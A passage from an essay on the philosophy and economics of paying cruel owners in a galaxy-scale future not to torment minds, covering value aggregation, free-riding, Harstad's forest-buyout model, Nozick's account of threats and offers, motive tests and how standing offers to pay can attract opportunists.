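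The simplest way to value the future is linearly, so that using twice as many resources well is twice as good, without limit. Suppose torment on one unit of resources is w times as bad as the best use of a unit is good. The future is then worth 0.99 − 0.01w. If w is 1, that comes to 0.98, and a buyout that left the cruel owner's holding empty would raise it to 0.99. Buyers should give up at most 1 percent of everything for that, but Bruno wants 9 percent. If w is 100, the future is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction, and the same buyout would raise it to 0.99. Accepting Bruno's terms is worthwhile once w is above 9.

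A buyer might believe in a high w because they think suffering matters more than happiness, or because they think the two matter equally but expect torment to take far fewer resources to produce than enough good to make up for it. Even with a w of 1, the torment could matter a great deal if the other owners waste their share. Forethought argues that the best uses of resources are probably far better than ordinary ones. If the other owners' uses are only a hundredth as good as the best, their 99 percent produces 0.0099 of value, and torment on 1 percent cancels all of it. These buyers also lose little by giving up some of their resources, since they weren't doing much good with them.

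Other moral views are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good a future can be. Suppose the limit is 1, and using a thousandth of all resources well is enough to reach it. The value of ending the torment then depends on whether we count goods and bads together or separately. If we count them together, we subtract the torment from the good before applying the limit. With a w of 1, this leaves 0.98 of all resources' worth of good, far more than the thousandth required, so the future is worth 1 with or without the torment. If we count them separately, the good reaches its limit of 1 and the torment reaches its own limit of −1. The future is worth 0, and ending the torment raises it to 1. If we count them separately but put no limit on bads, the torment counts for −10 and the future is worth −9.

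The table gives the value of the future before and after a buyout, ignoring the price:

| How value adds up | Torment as bad as the best use is good | Torment 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | 0.98 → 0.99 | −0.01 → 0.99 |
| Bounded, goods and bads together | 1 → 1 | −1 → 1 |
| Bounded, goods and bads separately | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Goods bounded, bads unbounded, separately | −9 → 1 | −999 → 1 |

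Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* covers cases like these for executed threats, where somebody carries out harm because another party refused a demand. The same reasoning applies to a sadist, because it depends only on how many resources go to harm and how much that harm counts. If a small but meaningful share goes to harm, Forethought considers a mostly great future likely only on views that are bounded, add goods and bads together, and don't weigh bads very heavily. On unbounded views, such a future is at best uncertain, partly because most resources would have to go to a very specific use.

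Forethought finds the view in the second row, where the buyout achieves nothing, quite implausible. It considers separate addition more natural, and calculates that under one model of separate addition, a future can't be mostly great if even one part in 10²² of its resources goes to harm. Some bounded views also behave like linear ones in practice. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including parts we can never reach, then everything humanity does changes a very large total only slightly, and small changes add up almost linearly.

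Few buyers will be sure which row is right. Suppose a buyer gives a 90 percent chance to the linear view with a w of 1, and a 10 percent chance to the third row. Paying Bruno's 9 percent would lower the value of the future from 0.98 to 0.90 on the linear view but raise it from 0 to 1 on the third row's view. The average gain is 0.028, so this buyer should pay, even though they think it is probably a bad deal. That result depends on measuring both views on the same scale, which is open to dispute.

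The buyers in the third row would gain nothing from ending the torment on nine tenths of the holding, since the remaining tenth is still enough to reach the limit of −1. Only the last few units matter to them, and an owner whose appetite for cruelty diminishes with each added unit charges the most for those. For the same reason, they would gain nothing by buying out one cruel owner if another with a similar holding carried on elsewhere.

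### Why each buyer leaves it to the others

Ending torment is a moral public good, meaning that many people value it for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally whether he or someone else paid to relieve it. He thought people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did.

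In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations. With no agreement, everyone makes simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all switched, each would get a million galaxies of the shared good, worth 1,000. But a person who kept making simulations while everyone else switched would get about 1,001, and a person who switched alone would get 0.001 instead of 1. Each person therefore does better by not switching, whatever the others do.

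Now suppose that Bruno owns 10,000 of the million galaxies and 990,000 other people own one each. His price is 90,000 galaxies. If each of the others values ending a galaxy of torment at a thousandth of a galaxy of their own, then ending all of it is worth 10 galaxies to each of them. If they split the price evenly, each would pay only an eleventh of a galaxy. Even if just 90,000 people took part and gave up everything they owned, each would gain more than they lost. But one person who spent an eleventh of a galaxy alone would end the torment on only about a hundredth of a galaxy, which is worth a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy to that person. Nobody therefore has a reason to pay for a small part alone, even though everybody would gladly pay their share of the whole purchase.

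An obvious remedy is a contract under which each person pledges an eleventh of a galaxy and nobody gives anything up unless enough others pledge. Forethought was initially optimistic that superintelligent AI would make such contracts work, but now thinks the free-rider problem is surprisingly hard to escape. Anyone who expects the contract to succeed without them has no reason to sign. If it requires every signature, a single owner who doesn't care about torment can block it, and owners who do care can pretend not to. Forethought adds that people might even modify their own minds so that they truly stop caring.

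Having more buyers does not always make this worse. In one such contract that Forethought analysed, larger groups were more likely to fund the shared good, because the gains from success grew faster than the difficulty of coordinating. Forethought warns that other arrangements might work differently, and it has more confidence in governments that can tax people. A tax-funded joint buyer would not need everyone's signature, but it would charge people who don't care about the torment. Social pressure may work in communities of hundreds or thousands, but a buyout would need far more people than that.

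Coordination also helps only if people buy more of a moral good when it becomes cheaper. Forethought notes that people today rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity after learning that charities do more good than they thought. If owners set aside a fixed 1 percent for moral causes, a contract that made buyouts a million times cheaper for each of them would raise no more money. They might also pool that money for a cause that benefits a narrower group. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a benefit to their nation a hundred times as much as one to everybody, and would therefore rather join a billion compatriots in funding the national benefit than ten billion people in funding the universal one.

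Buyers would be less tempted to free-ride if they accepted an argument called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains a great many agents who reason as you do, your decision to pay is evidence that they will pay too, in places you can never affect. So you can't expect to keep your galaxy while they all contribute. Forethought points out that even a dictator who owned everything would have this reason to fund shared goods. The argument's strength depends on whether we should act on such evidence, and on how closely the other agents' decisions match ours.

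### When people share a cruel goal

Technology that helps kind people fund their shared goals would help cruel people do the same. Forethought warns that sadism could be a shared goal, and that people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively. The survey of attitudes to hell is some evidence for this worry, even if few respondents would act on their answers.

Suppose 11 percent of the million galaxy owners want an eternal hell for evildoers, but each values a galaxy of hell only a thousandth as much as a galaxy for private use. None of them would build it alone. But if all 110,000 agreed to use their galaxies for it, each would value the result as much as 110 private galaxies, instead of the one they would otherwise have. Buying them out with private galaxies would take another 109 for each member, or about 12 million in total, but the society has only one million.

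However, each member would prefer to keep their own galaxy and let the others build hell, because withdrawing would lose them 0.001 and gain them 1. So the free-riding that stops buyers from paying would also stop this group from building, unless its members could sign a binding contract with each other. Buyers would do much better to approach members before they signed one.

Forethought doesn't expect harmful coalitions to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values are not directly opposed. That is reassuring on the linear view with a w of 1, but much less so on the views in the last two rows of the table, where a few such coalitions could cancel out everything good.

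### A buyer who can afford to wait

A single buyer has nobody to free-ride on, but may still not pay. Harstad explains why with a model of a forest owner and a buyer. In the working-paper drafts, the owner can cut the forest down and gain C, but the buyer would then lose a larger amount, E. The buyer can prevent this by paying a price P between C and E. In each period, the buyer first decides whether to pay. If the buyer doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut. If neither acts, they face the same choices in the next period. Both value a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now.

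If there were only one period, the buyer would pay, because otherwise the owner would cut. With many periods, neither side can settle on a predictable course. If the owner is sure the buyer will pay next year, the owner leaves the forest standing, provided that δP is more than C. But then the buyer has no reason to pay now, and the same will be true next year. If instead the buyer will never pay, the owner cuts immediately, so the buyer would do better to pay at once.

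Harstad finds that each side must therefore act with some probability. Let b be the probability that the buyer pays in a given period and c the probability that the owner then cuts if the buyer hasn't. The owner must be indifferent between cutting now and waiting one more period, which requires C = δ[bP + (1 − b)C]. The buyer must be indifferent between paying now and waiting one more period, which requires P = cE + (1 − c)δP. Leaving out the cost of guarding the forest, the solutions are

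b = C(1 − δ) / [δ(P − C)] and c = P(1 − δ) / (E − δP).

For example, suppose C is 10, E is 100, δ is 0.95 a year, and the two sides split the gains evenly, so P is 55. Each year the buyer pays with a probability of 1.2 percent, and if the buyer doesn't pay, the owner cuts the forest down with a probability of 5.8 percent. The owner has an 83 percent chance of eventually cutting it down, although the forest is worth ten times as much to the buyer standing as it is to the owner cut.

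Neither side has to act at random. If the forest is divisible, b and c can be the fractions that the buyer purchases and the owner cuts each year, so that the forest shrinks gradually. Harstad compares this to the legend of a woman who offered nine books of prophecy to the last king of Rome. He refused her price, so she burned three and asked the same price for the other six. He laughed, she burned three more, and he paid the original price for the last three. In a more recent case, villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute. After receiving little of the money, they slaughtered as many as 900 dolphins.

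### Higher stakes, higher prices and more buyers

A forest that matters more to the buyer can be safer or less safe, depending on its price. If E doubles to 200 and the price stays at 55, the chance that the buyer eventually purchases the forest rises from 17 to 39 percent. But if the two sides still split the gains evenly, the price rises to 105 and the chance falls to 10 percent, because the higher price makes waiting more attractive.

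The result is worst when the owner sets the price. In a 2011 draft, Harstad shows that the owner then asks for the full E, so the buyer gains nothing by paying. In the original example, there is a 0.6 percent chance that the buyer pays in the first year, and otherwise the owner cuts immediately. As both sides become more patient, the chance of a sale approaches zero.

The owner hardly benefits from charging more, either. In all these cases the owner's expected gain is C/δ, or about 10.5, barely better than cutting at once. A lower chance of being paid exactly offsets a higher price. The owner gains nothing by making the loss more painful to the buyer, but gains a good deal by raising C, because the buyer must then pay more readily to prevent the cutting. A sadist could raise C by becoming crueller or building better torture equipment, and an opportunist could try to fake both.

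The owner does damage faster when there are more buyers. Suppose each buyer would lose 100 if the owner cut the forest, and future gains lose value at 5 percent a year. In the version of the model where either side can act at any moment, the owner cuts at a rate of 6.1 percent a year with one buyer, 6.8 percent with two, and 7.5 percent with a great many. The rate at which somebody pays does not change. Each buyer hopes another will pay, so the risk of cutting has to be higher before any of them will pay.

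In a 2013 draft, Harstad adds that buyers are unlikely to go on sharing the burden. If one of them becomes slightly more likely to pay, the others do best to stop paying. One active buyer remains, and if the buyers differ only in how much they care, it is the one who cares most. In the society of a million galaxies, even that person would not come close to meeting Bruno's price. Buyers acting together as one could meet it, but they would still be tempted to wait. Harstad also finds, in a 2011 draft, that if the owner sets the price, buyers who act together are worse off as a group than they would be with one active buyer, because the owner raises the price to match their combined concern.

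### Leasing or buying

The same temptation to wait affects leases. In the drafts of Harstad's paper, leasing does better than buying only if the value of cutting is high, protection is costly for the buyer, and the buyer cares little about the forest. The published version drops the last condition.

In the 2013 draft, Harstad compares buying a forest with leasing it. A sale ends the standoff permanently. When a lease runs out, the buyer may again put off paying and the owner may cut, so with a series of short leases the owner almost certainly cuts the forest in the end. But owners who hope to lease the forest again have a reason to guard it against illegal loggers, and a local owner can often do so more cheaply than a foreign buyer. A high value of cutting also favours leasing, because it makes the buyer more likely to pay for another lease. Harstad finds that longer leases are better, and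 that a permanent lease is better than a purchase whenever guarding the forest would cost the buyer more than the owner.

A permanent restriction on use resembles a permanent lease, so it avoids the danger of a lapse. But it may not spare the buyers the work of guarding. The owner of a leased forest helps to protect it from loggers, whereas a sadist under a restriction is the person the buyers must guard against. If they buy a remote star system, they have to stop the sadist from taking it back, and if they only restrict its use, they have to inspect it for as long as the sadist owns it. The comparison with forests favours a restriction only if inspecting the system takes fewer resources than defending it.

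### How far the model fits a sadist

The buyer in this model is content as long as the owner does nothing, which fits a cruel owner who could torment people but hasn't started. Once the torment begins, the buyer loses something by waiting. Suppose the torment is as bad for the buyer as losing 5 a year, which at a δ of 0.95 adds up to 100 if it goes on forever. Waiting a year to pay 55 then means a total loss of 5 plus 0.95 × 55, or 57.25, so it is better to pay immediately. Paying still helps at this point because the owner can stop the torment, but couldn't undo cutting down a forest. A lone buyer may therefore be more willing to pay to end existing torment than to prevent it, and an owner who wants both the torment and the money has no reason to delay starting.

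The owner must also be willing to wait. In the example, an owner with a δ below about 0.18 would rather cut now than receive 55 next year. Harstad gives both sides the same δ, but only the owner's matters here. A buyer facing such an owner should pay at once if the price is less than the loss. An impulsive sadist might therefore be easier to buy out than a patient one. The model doesn't apply to owners who would refuse any price.

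Buyers must also be able to avoid negotiating. Harstad notes that if they couldn't, the two sides would reach an agreement immediately. AI delegates that constantly search for deals might make negotiations harder to avoid, although a buyer could instruct a delegate to ignore this owner. It also matters whether failed talks make the owner more likely to cut. In the 2011 draft, if they don't, a single buyer with any bargaining power can push the price down to C/δ, and then pays at once. The 2013 draft assumes that the owner cuts when talks fail, which seems right for a sadist who was holding back only in the hope of being paid.

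The least realistic assumption for a future with advanced AI may be that neither side can bind itself. Suppose the buyer could make an unbreakable promise to pay 55 in ten years if the owner does no harm before then. At a δ of 0.95, that promise is worth about 33 today. The owner would get 33 instead of 10.5, and the buyer would lose 33 instead of 55. Harstad finds outcomes in which fixed payment dates save the forest, but sets them aside because both sides would want to choose a new date whenever the buyer missed one. The iron-clad contracts that Forethought expects from superintelligence could prevent the two sides from changing the date.

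Finally, both sides in the model know exactly how much the owner would gain from doing harm, and the hostage already exists. Harstad deliberately leaves out private information, reputation and the incentive to take hostages. A real buyer would have to guess how much the owner enjoys cruelty, and whether the owner would have planned any if nobody would pay to prevent it.

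## Telling a fair sale from a payoff

Suppose two owners each ask for 55 units of resources in return for not tormenting anyone, and the buyers would count the torment as a loss of 100. Cora is a sincere seller: she enjoys cruelty and would torment people even if nobody could pay her to stop. Dennis is an opportunist who doesn't enjoy cruelty. He built torture chambers because he heard that people pay to prevent torment, and he has ordered his AI to use them if the buyers refuse.

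Paying either of them costs the buyers 55. Whether that leaves them better or worse off depends on what we compare it with:

| Compared with a world where... | Paying Cora leaves the buyers | Paying Dennis leaves the buyers |
|---|---|---|
| the buyers refuse | 45 better off | 45 better off |
| nobody could ever pay | 45 better off | 55 worse off |
| the seller never existed | 55 worse off | 55 worse off |

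Philosophers call the situation used for such a comparison a baseline. By default, Ord uses the baseline in the top row. It makes paying Dennis look as good as paying Cora, because Dennis has already committed himself to the harm by the time he names his price. The baseline in the bottom row makes the two payments look equally bad, so only the one in the middle row distinguishes them.

### Worse off than normal

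Modern arguments about threats mostly start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his conditions, one person coerces another out of doing something by credibly announcing a consequence that would make it less attractive, in order to prevent it. The other person must then hold back, at least partly to avoid that consequence. In a buyout, the act to be prevented is refusing to pay, and the consequence is torment. If the buyers refuse anyway, Nozick would say that the seller only attempted to coerce them.

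Ordinary sales also attach an unwelcome consequence to not paying. A travel agent, for example, provides no holiday unless the customer pays. To tell a threat from an offer, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber makes a threat because people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt. The travel agent makes an offer, since a customer who doesn't pay wouldn't normally get a holiday anyway.

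Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what we predict will happen or what morality requires. Kiener's *Coercion*, another encyclopedia entry, quotes Nozick's main example of the difference. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what we would predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which he is not beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

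Cora is in much the same position as the slave owner. She would torment people anyway, so we could describe her as offering relief. But the buyers prefer the baseline without torment, so her proposal is a threat under Nozick's rule.

But the rule also condemns friendly moral trades. Suppose Paul, the meat-eater in Ord's example, proposes to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives money to the poor. Victoria predicts he will otherwise go on eating meat, but she thinks he ought to stop, and she prefers the world in which he does. By Nozick's rule, Paul is threatening her. The same is true of any seller whose conduct the buyer considers wrong. We could clear Paul by deciding that Victoria is mistaken about animals, but moral trade was attractive because it let people make deals without settling such questions.

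Michael Gorr lets the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case, with a few restrictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepts that if a neighbour strongly disapproves of a man's television habits, the man coerces him by offering to change them for a fee. On that view, nearly any offer to stop an activity in exchange for money is coercive if the buyer dislikes the activity enough.

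Alan Wertheimer's theory is more demanding. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and it coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This fits a robbery well, but Cora makes her proposal to the buyers and violates the rights of her victims. Read literally, the theory implies that someone who will torture a stranger unless you pay has not threatened you. Mitchell Berman avoids this result by asking whether carrying out the threat would be immoral, whoever suffers. By that standard, Cora's proposal and Dennis's are equally wrongful. That seems right, but it doesn't help the buyers work out what they would get for their money.

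Predictions raise problems of their own. After years of a protection racket, shopkeepers expect broken windows whenever they miss a payment, but this doesn't turn the racketeers' demands into offers. Departing from past behavior isn't always a threat either. In Harry Frankfurt's example, as presented in a 2026 university handout on *Coercion*, a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Similarly, an owner who has resisted an urge to be cruel for a century and now wants payment to go on resisting might be sincere. We need to predict what the seller would do if nobody could pay.

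Even a sincere seller may have forced up the price. David Zimmerman argues that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other side from a better option. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an employer offers starvation wages on an island while preventing the inhabitants from building boats to leave. Cora resembles that employer if she has armed her star system so heavily that nobody can rescue her victims. Her cruelty is genuine, but if she had not armed the system, the buyers might have been able to stop her for much less than 55.

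### If the seller had never existed

Nozick returned to the subject in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book on what the state may justly do, and made a different comparison. If you buy bread, you are better off than if the baker had never existed, but if you pay someone not to harm you, you are no better off than if that person had never existed or had never had anything to do with you. This distinguishes a security guard who protects you from other people from a racketeer who takes your money in return for not harming you.

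Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses a similar baseline. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had "never been in the picture".

Cora fails this test because her buyers are paying 55 for a world without her torment, which they would have had for free if she had never existed. Paul also fails it, because if he had never existed, he would have eaten no meat and Victoria would have kept her 1 percent.

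Nozick saw that it was too crude to ask only whether an exchange leaves the buyer better off than if the seller didn't exist, so he added a second condition. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up a hideous structure on his own land, which he has a right to do. You would be better off if he didn't exist, because nobody else would want to build such a thing. Paying him not to build is a productive exchange if he really wants the structure, but an unproductive one if he drew up the plans only so that you would pay him to drop them. An exchange is therefore unproductive only if it leaves the buyer no better off than if the seller didn't exist and the seller has no reason to carry out his plan other than to be paid for dropping it.

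As a check, Nozick imagines that such payments are impossible and that everybody knows it. Dennis would then have no reason to build his torture chambers, so his buyers would be better off. Cora's buyers would be worse off, because the torment would go ahead and they could not stop it. They may wish that she had never existed, but since she does exist, they are glad they can pay her not to do it.

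Forethought's essay contains both comparisons without separating them. It considers a world without Alice, and it also points out that the victim of a threat may think the world is worse because somebody made the threat, whether or not they give in. That is true of Dennis's buyers, but not of Cora's, who would have faced the same torment even if she had never mentioned payment.

Cora's sale is therefore productive by Nozick's full definition, but this doesn't mean that he would approve of it. In a footnote, he says that a racketeer can't defend himself by being a sadist who enjoys the work, because morality rules out the violence whether or not anyone charges for refraining. Cora's buyers get something for their money, but she is selling them restraint that she already owed her victims. Whether paying her concedes a right to do harm is a separate question.

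Nozick also limits what some sellers may charge. A writer who discovers a secret while researching a book may charge for leaving it out, but only enough to cover the lost royalties, even if the person with the secret would pay more. If the same limit applied to an owner who would stop tormenting people for 3 units, the owner could charge only 3 even if the buyers would pay up to 5, because anything more would reward the owner for the buyers' distress.

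If a blackmailer hadn't existed, somebody else might have found the same secret and demanded more. Nozick thinks it isn't worth rewriting the definition to exclude such cases, but the complication matters a good deal for galaxies. If Cora had never existed, somebody else would probably own her star system, and that person might be kinder or even crueller. To use a world without Cora as a baseline, the buyers would have to decide who would own the system instead.

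### If nobody could pay

The motive test uses only Nozick's second condition. A seller passes if they would do the harm even if nobody could pay to prevent it. Cora passes because she would torment people anyway, and Dennis fails.

Nozick's 1969 essay already contains a version of this idea in its distinction between threats and warnings. *Coercion* (2026), another handout from the same university course, explains it with an employer who tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open in that case and says it only to frighten them, and a warning if the employer would prefer to close and is only informing them. The handout treats it as disputed which of the two it is when the employer really would close but also hopes to influence the vote.

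Cora belongs in this disputed category, since she really would torment people but mentions it because she hopes to be paid. The handout compares the employer to a teacher who tells a lazy student that they are going to fail. The teacher wants the student to work harder but would not fail anyone just to make laziness less attractive, so Nozick regards this as a warning. That reasoning suggests that Cora is also warning the buyers, but it is hard to reconcile with the verdict on the slave owner, who would also have done the harm anyway. Nozick's account of coercion therefore does not clearly settle the case of a sincere sadist.

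Many sellers will be partly sincere. An owner might torment minds on 2 units if nobody could pay them to stop, but prepare to do so on 10 because buyers exist. Krauss gives a more familiar example: an omnivore wants more than the market price for giving up meat, so he threatens to buy hundreds of pounds of it and throw it away. He does like meat, so a buyer who pays him to become a vegetarian gets a real reduction, but only in the meat he would otherwise have eaten. It is therefore better to ask how much harm a seller would do unpaid than whether they would do any.

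The test shows only whether someone would do the harm even if nobody would pay to prevent it, so passing it doesn't make a person morally better. Cora enjoys agony and Dennis would rather nobody suffered, but hers is the price that may be worth paying. For this purpose, the word "threat" is most useful if it refers only to a commitment to do harm unless paid, made in order to be paid. In this sense Dennis is making a threat and Cora is not, though what she plans to do is at least as bad.

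### Four sellers

In *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), Jeff Kaufman imagines two neighbours who live by the ocean. One is considering a second storey that would block the other's view, and offers not to build it in return for a payment. If he wants the extension, but would get less from it than his neighbour gets from the view, both gain from the deal. If he came up with the extension only to get money, the neighbour is paying for nothing. Kaufman calls the proposal extortion in either case, and asks why we prohibit a trade that can make both people better off. He suspects the reason is that the neighbour can't easily tell a genuine plan from an invented one.

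Krauss, drawing on the legal scholar Stephen Sachs, describes a real case from 2005, in which a man set up a website with photographs of his rabbit, Toby, and threatened to kill and eat him unless people sent $50,000. This is a threat compared with what we would predict, because people don't normally eat their pets. Compared with what morality requires, it is a threat only if eating a rabbit is wrong, which most people who eat meat would deny. Kiener notes that some philosophers would still object, because they think it can be illegitimate to attach a demand to an act that is permissible in itself, as blackmailers do.

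Toby's owner almost certainly fails the motive test, because a man who just wanted to eat his rabbit would not have needed to build a website. Even if he was looking forward to the meal, Nozick's limit on prices would allow him to charge only about what a rabbit dinner is worth.

A fanatic who believes that sinners deserve torment would reject the buyers' moral baseline. If sinners ought to be punished, then sparing them is a favour, and it is reasonable to charge for it. Nozick says that his comparison with a world without the seller doesn't apply if the buyer deserved to be harmed by the seller. The fanatic would also say that this exception covers any sinner who tries to pay.

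A fanatic who believes in a duty to torment people passes the motive test as easily as Cora does. One who believes in a duty to build temples might also threaten torment, but only to raise money for the temples, since someone who will use any means for a cause has no reason to rule out extortion. The two might belong to the same movement and make identical demands, but only the first would torment people without any prospect of payment.

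The table shows how all of these sellers do on each test, with the neighbour listed twice because Kaufman leaves his motive open:

| Seller | Compared with what we would predict | Compared with what morality requires | Would the buyers be worse off if the seller had never existed? | Would the seller do it unpaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who wants the extension | Offer | Offer, if he is entitled to build | No | Yes |
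| Neighbour who only wants money | Threat | Offer, if he is entitled to build | No | No |
| Toby's owner | Threat | Threat, if eating rabbits is wrong | No | Probably not |
| Sincere sadist | Offer | Threat | No | Yes |
| Fanatic who thinks the harm is a duty | Offer | Threat on the buyers' view, offer on the fanatic's | No | Yes |

The fourth column is the same for everyone, so buyers can't use it to decide whom to pay. The moral column depends on whose morality we use, and it is the same for the two neighbours. The predictions match the motive test in every row, because we can't predict what a seller would do without payment unless we know why they want to do it.

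### Knowing what a seller would have done

A buyer therefore needs to know what the seller would do if nobody could pay. Ord calls confidence about this "counterfactual trust" and distinguishes it from "factual trust", which is confidence that the other side will keep to the deal. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul will avoid meat, and counterfactual trust that he wasn't about to give it up anyway.

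Ord suggests well-known ways to deal with a lack of factual trust, such as inspecting receipts, calling off the deal if someone cheats, or having each side deposit money that they lose if they break the deal. But even a perfectly enforced contract can't show what Paul would have done without it. Ord adds that Paul may not know either. He might be fairly sure that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian this year, but much less sure about the next ten.

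The problem rarely comes up in shops. Kaufman observes that nobody buying milk worries that the store would otherwise have given it away. He thinks that when counterfactual trust is a serious concern in ordinary trade, the case is nearly always extortion. Ord expects moral trade to work best when the deal is short and the parties are friends or have a reputation for honesty. But in a buyout, a restriction on use may have to last as long as the holding does, and buyers would not naturally take a sadist's word.

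Buyers can waste money on a sincere seller as well as on an opportunist. Someone who sincerely intends to torment people might have lost interest after a year or had a religious conversion. Buyers who pay for a thousand years of restraint may therefore be paying for 999 years in which the seller wouldn't have tormented anyone anyway.

Suppose the buyers are choosing whether to pay 55, and think there is a probability q that the seller would otherwise cause a loss of 100. Considering this deal alone, they should pay if q is above 0.55, because the expected loss from refusing is then more than 55. The chance that the seller is an opportunist who is bluffing lowers q, because a bluffer will do nothing if they refuse. But Dennis has ordered his AI to carry out the threat, so q is 1 and the calculation favours paying him. The reason to refuse him has to come from outside this deal, for example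 from the effect that paying him would have on the number of threats.

### Evidence of a seller's motive

The best evidence would be how the owner behaved before anyone thought of paying. An owner who tormented minds for fifty years, in secret and at some expense, was probably not doing it to be paid to stop. Secrecy is a useful sign because a threat works only if the other side hears about it. A website like the one about Toby suggests a threat, though even a sincere seller has to tell somebody to make a sale.

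This evidence loses much of its value once buyouts are common. An opportunist who knows that buyers look for a long record of secret cruelty can begin building one and arrange for somebody to discover it. He would then have done real harm to qualify for payment. Buyers might do better to rely on behaviour from before the first buyout, but they could not judge younger owners this way.

The price may also help. An owner who says that cruelty is the only thing worth having, but quickly settles for a modest estate, was either exaggerating or bluffing. But Agnes would sincerely accept such a deal, because her ten distant galaxies were worth less to her than an estate near the Sun. A low price is good for the buyers either way, but they can't tell from it whether the owner genuinely wanted the harm.

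Kaufman describes a milder version of the problem among charities. A charity that says it can save a life for a certain sum is claiming that somebody will die if the donor doesn't give, and it has an incentive to understate the sum. He thinks independent evaluators mostly solve this by studying what a charity achieves and how much more money it can use. Evaluators can learn about a charity from places where it doesn't operate, but the only direct way to find out what a cruel owner does when nobody pays is not to pay, and by then it is too late to help the victims.

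### Owners who can change what they want

So far, owners' desires have been fixed, even if buyers couldn't see them. Advanced technology may change that. Forethought expects that people will be able to alter their own natures dramatically, and that some will upload their minds and modify themselves into very different forms.

An opportunist could use this technology to become a sincere sadist. Suppose Dennis has himself altered so that he loves cruelty. He would now torment people even if nobody could pay him to stop, and he could prove this to anyone who examined his mind. His demand also becomes more credible, because he will enjoy the cruelty if the buyers refuse. But before the change Dennis had better uses for his galaxies, and he took the risk of altering himself because he expected to be paid.

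To catch an owner who changed his own desires in order to be paid, the motive test has to cover whether he would have come to have those desires if nobody could pay. Desires can change this way even without technology. Ord's man who starts eating meat in order to be paid to stop might end up unable to imagine life without steak. It is not obvious how far back the test should go, because an owner's parents might have raised him to be cruel after seeing a neighbour get rich from a buyout.

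The buyers would still face a hard decision if they knew this history, because the new Dennis really will torment people unless they pay. Refusing him might discourage others from altering themselves, but it would not help his victims.

Sincere sellers could use the same technology to raise their prices. Bruno wanted 10 more units to accept a restriction if harmless uses were half as good to him as cruelty, and 90 more if they were a tenth as good. He could raise his price from 10 to 90 by dulling his enjoyment of everything except cruelty. Of those 90 units, 80 would be payment for a change he made in order to be paid. Asking whether he would do the harm anyway would not reveal this, because his cruelty would be genuine both before and after the change.

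### Could AI settle the question?

AI could help most by keeping records. If owners act through AI systems, those systems may hold a detailed history of what each owner asked for and when. An inspector that found Dennis's instruction to use the torture chambers only if the buyers refused would know he was making a threat. If Cora's instructions never mentioned buyers, that would count in her favour. A sincere seller has a reason to open these records, since proof of sincerity makes a sale more likely and buyers could be suspicious of anyone who kept theirs closed.

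A careful opportunist would leave no such instruction. He could order the torment without conditions while privately intending to cancel it when somebody paid. Detecting this would require examining the owner's mind as well as the records. The inspector would also have to establish that the owner had not altered his own mind, or find out why he had. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and an owner might reasonably fear that a system with access to his mind would reveal the lowest price he would accept.

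An AI could also simulate the owner in a society where buyouts are impossible and watch what happens. This comes closest to answering the motive test directly, but a copy that suspected it was being tested would have a strong reason to behave cruelly. The simulation would also need victims, and if they were simulated faithfully they might really suffer, in which case the buyers would have caused some of the torment they wanted to prevent.

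A less detailed prediction would avoid that danger, but it would give the buyers only a probability. It would also have to be about someone whose character formed without any prospect of payment. If the owner grew up surrounded by buyouts, the AI would have to work out who they would have been without them.

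## How a standing offer to pay can produce threats

When buyers pay Cora 55 units not to torment anyone, other owners learn that being willing to torment people can earn them 55 units. Some of them may then follow Dennis's example and threaten torment for the money. A payment that looks worthwhile by itself can therefore leave buyers worse off by attracting more sellers.

The argument has four premises:

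1. Owners expect buyers to pay people who seem likely to do grave harm.
2. An owner with no wish to do harm can imitate such a wish or acquire it.
3. Doing so costs less than the buyers pay.
4. Buyers can't tell these owners from the ones who would do the harm anyway.

If all four are true, opportunists can make a profit, and they will keep coming forward for as long as the profit lasts.

### Ten sadists and their imitators

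Suppose ten sincere sellers would each do harm that the buyers count as a loss of 100, but would refrain for 20. The buyers pay 200 and avert a loss of 1,000, so they are 800 better off than if nobody could pay. Now suppose an owner with no interest in cruelty can look just as dangerous by spending 5. If the buyers pay 20 to anyone who looks dangerous, each owner who does this profits by 15.

Opportunists add to the bill without adding to the harm that the policy averts, because they would have done nothing if nobody could pay. With n opportunists, the buyers pay 20 × (10 + n) to avert the same 1,000. They break even at 40 opportunists:

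| Opportunists | Buyers pay | Buyers' gain or loss compared with a world where nobody could pay | Opportunists spend on looking dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 better off | 0 |
| 20 | 600 | 400 better off | 100 |
| 40 | 1,000 | No difference | 200 |
| 200 | 4,200 | 3,200 worse off | 1,000 |

The buyers could easily pass 40 without noticing, because each time they face the same choice between paying 20 and risking the loss of 100. Paying the two-hundredth opportunist looks as worthwhile as paying the first sadist.

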